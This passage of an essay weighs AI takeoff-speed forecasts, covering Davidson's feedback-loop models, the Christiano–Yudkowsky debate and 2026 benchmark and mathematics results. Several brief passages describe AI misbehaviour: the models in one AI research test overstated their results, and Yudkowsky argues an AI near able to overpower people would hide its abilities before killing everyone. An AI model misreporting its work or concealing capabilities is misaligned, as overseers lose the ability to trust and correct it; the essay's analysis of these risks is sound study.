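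Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. They expect the software loop to start first because it needs no new factories. In their model, a loop accelerates if doubling the research input more than doubles the output, because each doubling then comes faster than the last. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that the software loop alone can sustain acceleration at about 50 percent. These estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

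If "input" means all the research effort so far, r doublings of output per doubling of input correspond to p = 1/r − 1. For software, the central estimate gives a p of about −0.2, and the range runs from −0.7 to 1.5. For hardware, Davidson and colleagues report about five doublings, which gives a p of about −0.8, the same value that follows from Thorstad's figures. Box 4's value of −1 implies more explosive progress than any value in the software range. At the top of that range, where p is 1.5, progress would slow even if AI did all the research. Davidson and colleagues test whether p is below 0, which is stricter than Bostrom's sentence requires, because AI can avoid slowing down after crossover with any p up to 1.

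Better algorithms already account for much of AI's progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need only about a sixth of the training computation they needed the year before to reach the same capability. If that rate held, Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold gain would take a little over six years.

This favours the software loop, because AI can improve algorithms without waiting for new chips. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and copying AI researchers doesn't provide more of it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing power. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, so their model isn't evidence against one, but it shows how much depends on whether AI researchers can make progress with the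 chips they have.

How close AI is to crossover is also in dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one OpenAI model carried out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague prompt. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people make a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in the work it gives Claude. Anthropic also said no AI could yet design its own successor without human help. If people choose which new ideas to try, their small share of the decisions can still be a large share of the optimization power.

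Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could come up with such an idea. They asked the models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores don't show that they could have invented it. One method is a small sample, and a low score in October 2026 is weak evidence about models a year later. But if most algorithmic progress comes from ideas like this one, the models in the test were still well short of crossover.

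## How to test the forecast against gradual-progress views

Bostrom's formula gives the speed at which AI improves, but not how much the world will have changed by the time AI reaches human level. Paul Christiano made that the main issue in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that people nearly always build a slightly worse version of a machine first, and that if this version is almost as useful, it changes the world before the better one arrives. On this continuity view, very powerful AI will transform the economy before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI.

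### The four-year test

Christiano turned this into a forecast about world output. He expects output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise the forecast could hardly be wrong, because a year in which output doubles normally falls within a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that output has been doubling about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes steady growth of 19 percent a year, but growth doesn't have to be steady to meet the test. Output would also double in four years if it grew 3 percent a year for three years and then 83 percent in the fourth. Christiano could therefore win even if the economy looked ordinary until about a year before output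 began to double annually.

The usual name for Christiano's view, "slow takeoff", is misleading, because he expects AI to pass human level and growth to become explosive. He thinks the step from very powerful systems to incredibly powerful ones will take years, not decades, which is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. He also told Alexander that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He and Bostrom could both be right that AI will not stop at human level, because Christiano disputes a different claim, that the world will look ordinary before AI reaches that level.

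Yudkowsky thinks economic growth may well look ordinary until AI suddenly kills everyone. When he debated the essay with Christiano in an online chat in 2021, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until then. He thought weaker AI would barely affect output, partly because regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads. He also argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, and that an AI nearly able to overpower people has a reason to hide its abilities until it can.

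He also denied that a nearly finished technology has nearly the same effect as a finished one. He pointed out that nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Alexander illustrates the point with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, changes society completely.

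The argument from regulation is weaker for work that people do entirely on computers. Programmers and mathematicians don't need a licence to use AI, so delays in approving cars and vaccines wouldn't stop AI from changing their work early.

### The jump from chimpanzees to humans

Christiano considers human evolution the best argument against his gradual-progress view. The step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee roughly quadrupled the number of neurons but made little difference. The step from chimpanzee to human roughly quadrupled it again, and humans built spaceships. This second step took about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. Alexander calculates that the same share of AI's history is about one year, though he calls the comparison forced.

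Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. Simple changes could therefore have made them much better at both, but chimpanzees gained too little from such changes for evolution to favour them. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once it had one, but a company that cared about profit would soon set one up.

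Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are useless at technology because they aren't general. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet they can do the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear plant. He argued that because natural selection adds a few genes at a time, some fairly small change in design must have opened up many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar change. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, and that systems such as GPT-3 already had a shallow kind of generality.

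His argument is good evidence that such a change was available to apes, but it doesn't show that today's AI still lacks it or that developers will get it all at once. Christiano's reply also has a gap, because a company can't optimize for an idea that nobody there has had. Events since 2021 favour Christiano on this point. GPT-3's generality was shallow, but it has become much deeper over several generations of language models, and each generation was useful enough to pay for work on the next.

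### A continuous path can still be fast

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson estimated how long a gradual takeoff would last. He defines the takeoff as the period from when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. He measures progress in effective compute, the computation used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

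*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains Davidson's model, in which he guesses that AI able to do every task needs between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, most likely around ten thousand times. Effective compute grows faster and faster because investors spend more as AI looks more promising and because AI takes over part of the research. Chip production and long training runs slow this growth. In Davidson's central estimate, AI goes from doing a fifth of tasks to doing all of them in about three years, and superintelligence follows one to twelve months later.

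The last step is so short because so many copies of the AI could do the research. Davidson estimates that if training the first AI that can do everything takes four months, a tenth of the computers used could then run 100 million copies of it as software researchers. He assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI software will by then take four million years of one researcher's work, a hundred times what it takes now. The copies would do that much work in about two weeks, and Davidson allows about a month.

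Progress in the model is continuous but steep, which Alexander compares to the face of Mount Everest. A gradualist can therefore accept nearly everything in Bostrom's sentence, including its prediction that AI will swoosh past human level.

Davidson's numbers are mostly educated guesses. He gives about a 25 percent chance that going from 20 to 100 percent takes less than a year, and about a 20 percent chance that it takes more than ten. There is no explosion if the copies mostly hinder one another's work or spend their time waiting for chips. The model also assumes that developers don't discover a new kind of AI that uses computing power much more efficiently. Yudkowsky expects such a discovery, so the model can't count as evidence against him.

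### Weeks, hours and the Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky's forecast of a rise within "weeks or hours" comes from *What I Think If Not Why*, part of his 2008 debate with Hanson. He expected AI to become far smarter than anything else around and to quickly produce technology that would take people decades. He gave no date, so the forecast can't have failed yet.

Alexander described what such a takeoff would look like in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). On January 1, a toy AI is as smart as a cow. By February 1, it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and has started building a ring around the sun.

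On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof is correct. Several independent programs had checked it, and two others had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

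Alpöge's timeline runs for 41 days, from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result he built on, to November 16. That is not much longer than Alexander's month, but AI was already far above the level of a cow at the start. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a year after a Google DeepMind system reached silver. Alpöge also guided the early work himself, though he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

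All this fits the continuity view, since weaker AI mathematicians came first and people could watch them improve, but watching didn't help people predict the date of the proof. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035 just before the announcement, and in July had expected one in the 2040s. Some of these forecasts were probably out of date, as he points out, but even fresh ones would have been years off. Yudkowsky was right about this when he argued in 2021 that people can't tell from a smooth trend when AI will become able to do the things that matter.

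Yudkowsky also won a bet with Christiano. After their 2021 debate, the only disagreement they could find to bet on was whether AI would reach an agreed standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought more likely than Christiano did. The result counts against Christiano's estimate of how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but it provides little evidence about whether progress comes in jumps, because AI had already reached silver-medal level the year before.

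Yudkowsky calls the Riemann proof the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerous AI. He compares it to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, when weapons need 90. In his view, the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test with a definite result, including improving AI. That conclusion seems hasty, because a computer can check a finished proof with certainty and little computation, whereas testing an idea for training AI takes expensive experiments whose results people can misread. When Epoch AI tested models in October, they were still poor at inventing such ideas.

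World output has kept growing at roughly 3 percent a year since OpenAI released ChatGPT, for a total of about an eighth in four years. Neither the four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling in Christiano's test has happened, so the test is still unresolved.

But his 2018 view is hard to reconcile with the one-in-three chance he now gives of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Output would have to grow by more than 80 percent in that year to complete a four-year doubling by the end of it. The four-year doubling could still come before the one-year doubling, but superintelligence would already have arrived in an economy that weaker AI had barely sped up, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

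### Is there one station to pass?

If intelligence is many abilities rather than a single scale, AI reaches human level in each at a different time. It reached human level in chess decades ago but still hasn't in some kinds of work.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He gives a score of 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

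Epoch AI published a very different result the same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and had people grade the results. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and stuck with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

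The result shows that a model can score high on a reasoning test and still do mediocre professional work. It concerns the upper part of the human range, where two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. It doesn't show that AI has yet to reach Humanville, because the typical adult Bostrom uses as his baseline couldn't do Epoch's research either.

Both sides can claim this unevenness as support. Suppose a research project has ten equal parts, and AI does nine of them a hundred times as fast as people while people do the tenth. The project then runs about nine times as fast as before. A gradualist can point out that AI has transformed the project long before it can do everything. When AI learns the last part and does it just as fast, the project goes from nine times to a hundred times its original speed. Yudkowsky could say that a single new skill caused this jump.

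Uneven abilities also change what it means for AI to stop at human level. If general human level means matching people at everything, AI reaches it only when its weakest ability does. By then most of its other abilities are far beyond human level, so AI is never the equal of a typical person. Bostrom would be right that AI doesn't stop at human level, but partly because it would have covered much of the distance to superintelligence before its weakest ability caught up.

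### Observations that would separate the two views

World output is a poor early test. As Alexander remarks, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so their forecasts look the same until the end.

AI revenue might provide an earlier test. In 2023 Christiano suggested that, on the sudden view, general AI systems could be earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year when takeoff begins, with each tenfold step equally likely. On his own view, they will earn tens of trillions a year before takeoff. Each tenfold rise in revenue without a takeoff is therefore evidence against the sudden view. Revenue has since passed $10 billion, which is halfway through the tenfold steps. By his reasoning, this doubles the odds in favour of gradual progress.

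One reader objected that people who expect a sudden takeoff need not predict anything about today's systems, because they don't see them as early versions of AGI. Christiano answered that they must at least predict that these systems won't transform the world before AGI arrives. That seems right, but most of the evidence will then come from the last few steps before AGI, when AI revenue would be a noticeable share of the world economy. Investment figures already favour Christiano somewhat. In 2021 he expected hundreds of billions of dollars or more to go into AI before superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical. Companies now spend that much every year.

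The difference between the forecast and gradual-progress views should appear in AI research sooner than in the wider economy. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come well before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to nuclear reactors, where each neutron sets off an average number of further neutrons, and an average of 0.999 is hugely different from 1.001. If each improvement to AI leads to k further improvements, and k is below 1, a single improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − k), including itself. That total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999, and if k is 1 or more, the chain may never end.

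The comparison supports Yudkowsky's claim that a small change can have an enormous effect. But it also means there would be a warning, because the total rises a hundredfold before k reaches 1. If k rose over years, anyone tracking how much AI speeds up its own development would notice. Yudkowsky thinks the warning might last only days. So it matters whether research speeds up a little more with each new model, or hardly at all until one model takes over all of it.

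One test, drawn from the chimpanzee argument, is to watch how AI's remaining weaknesses disappear. If Yudkowsky is right about generality, one change in design should fix many of them at once. A model might go from failing all of Epoch's tasks to passing nearly all of them, and improve just as much at jobs its developers never trained it for. If Christiano is right, models will pass a few tasks at a time, and companies will use each partial success before the next one comes.
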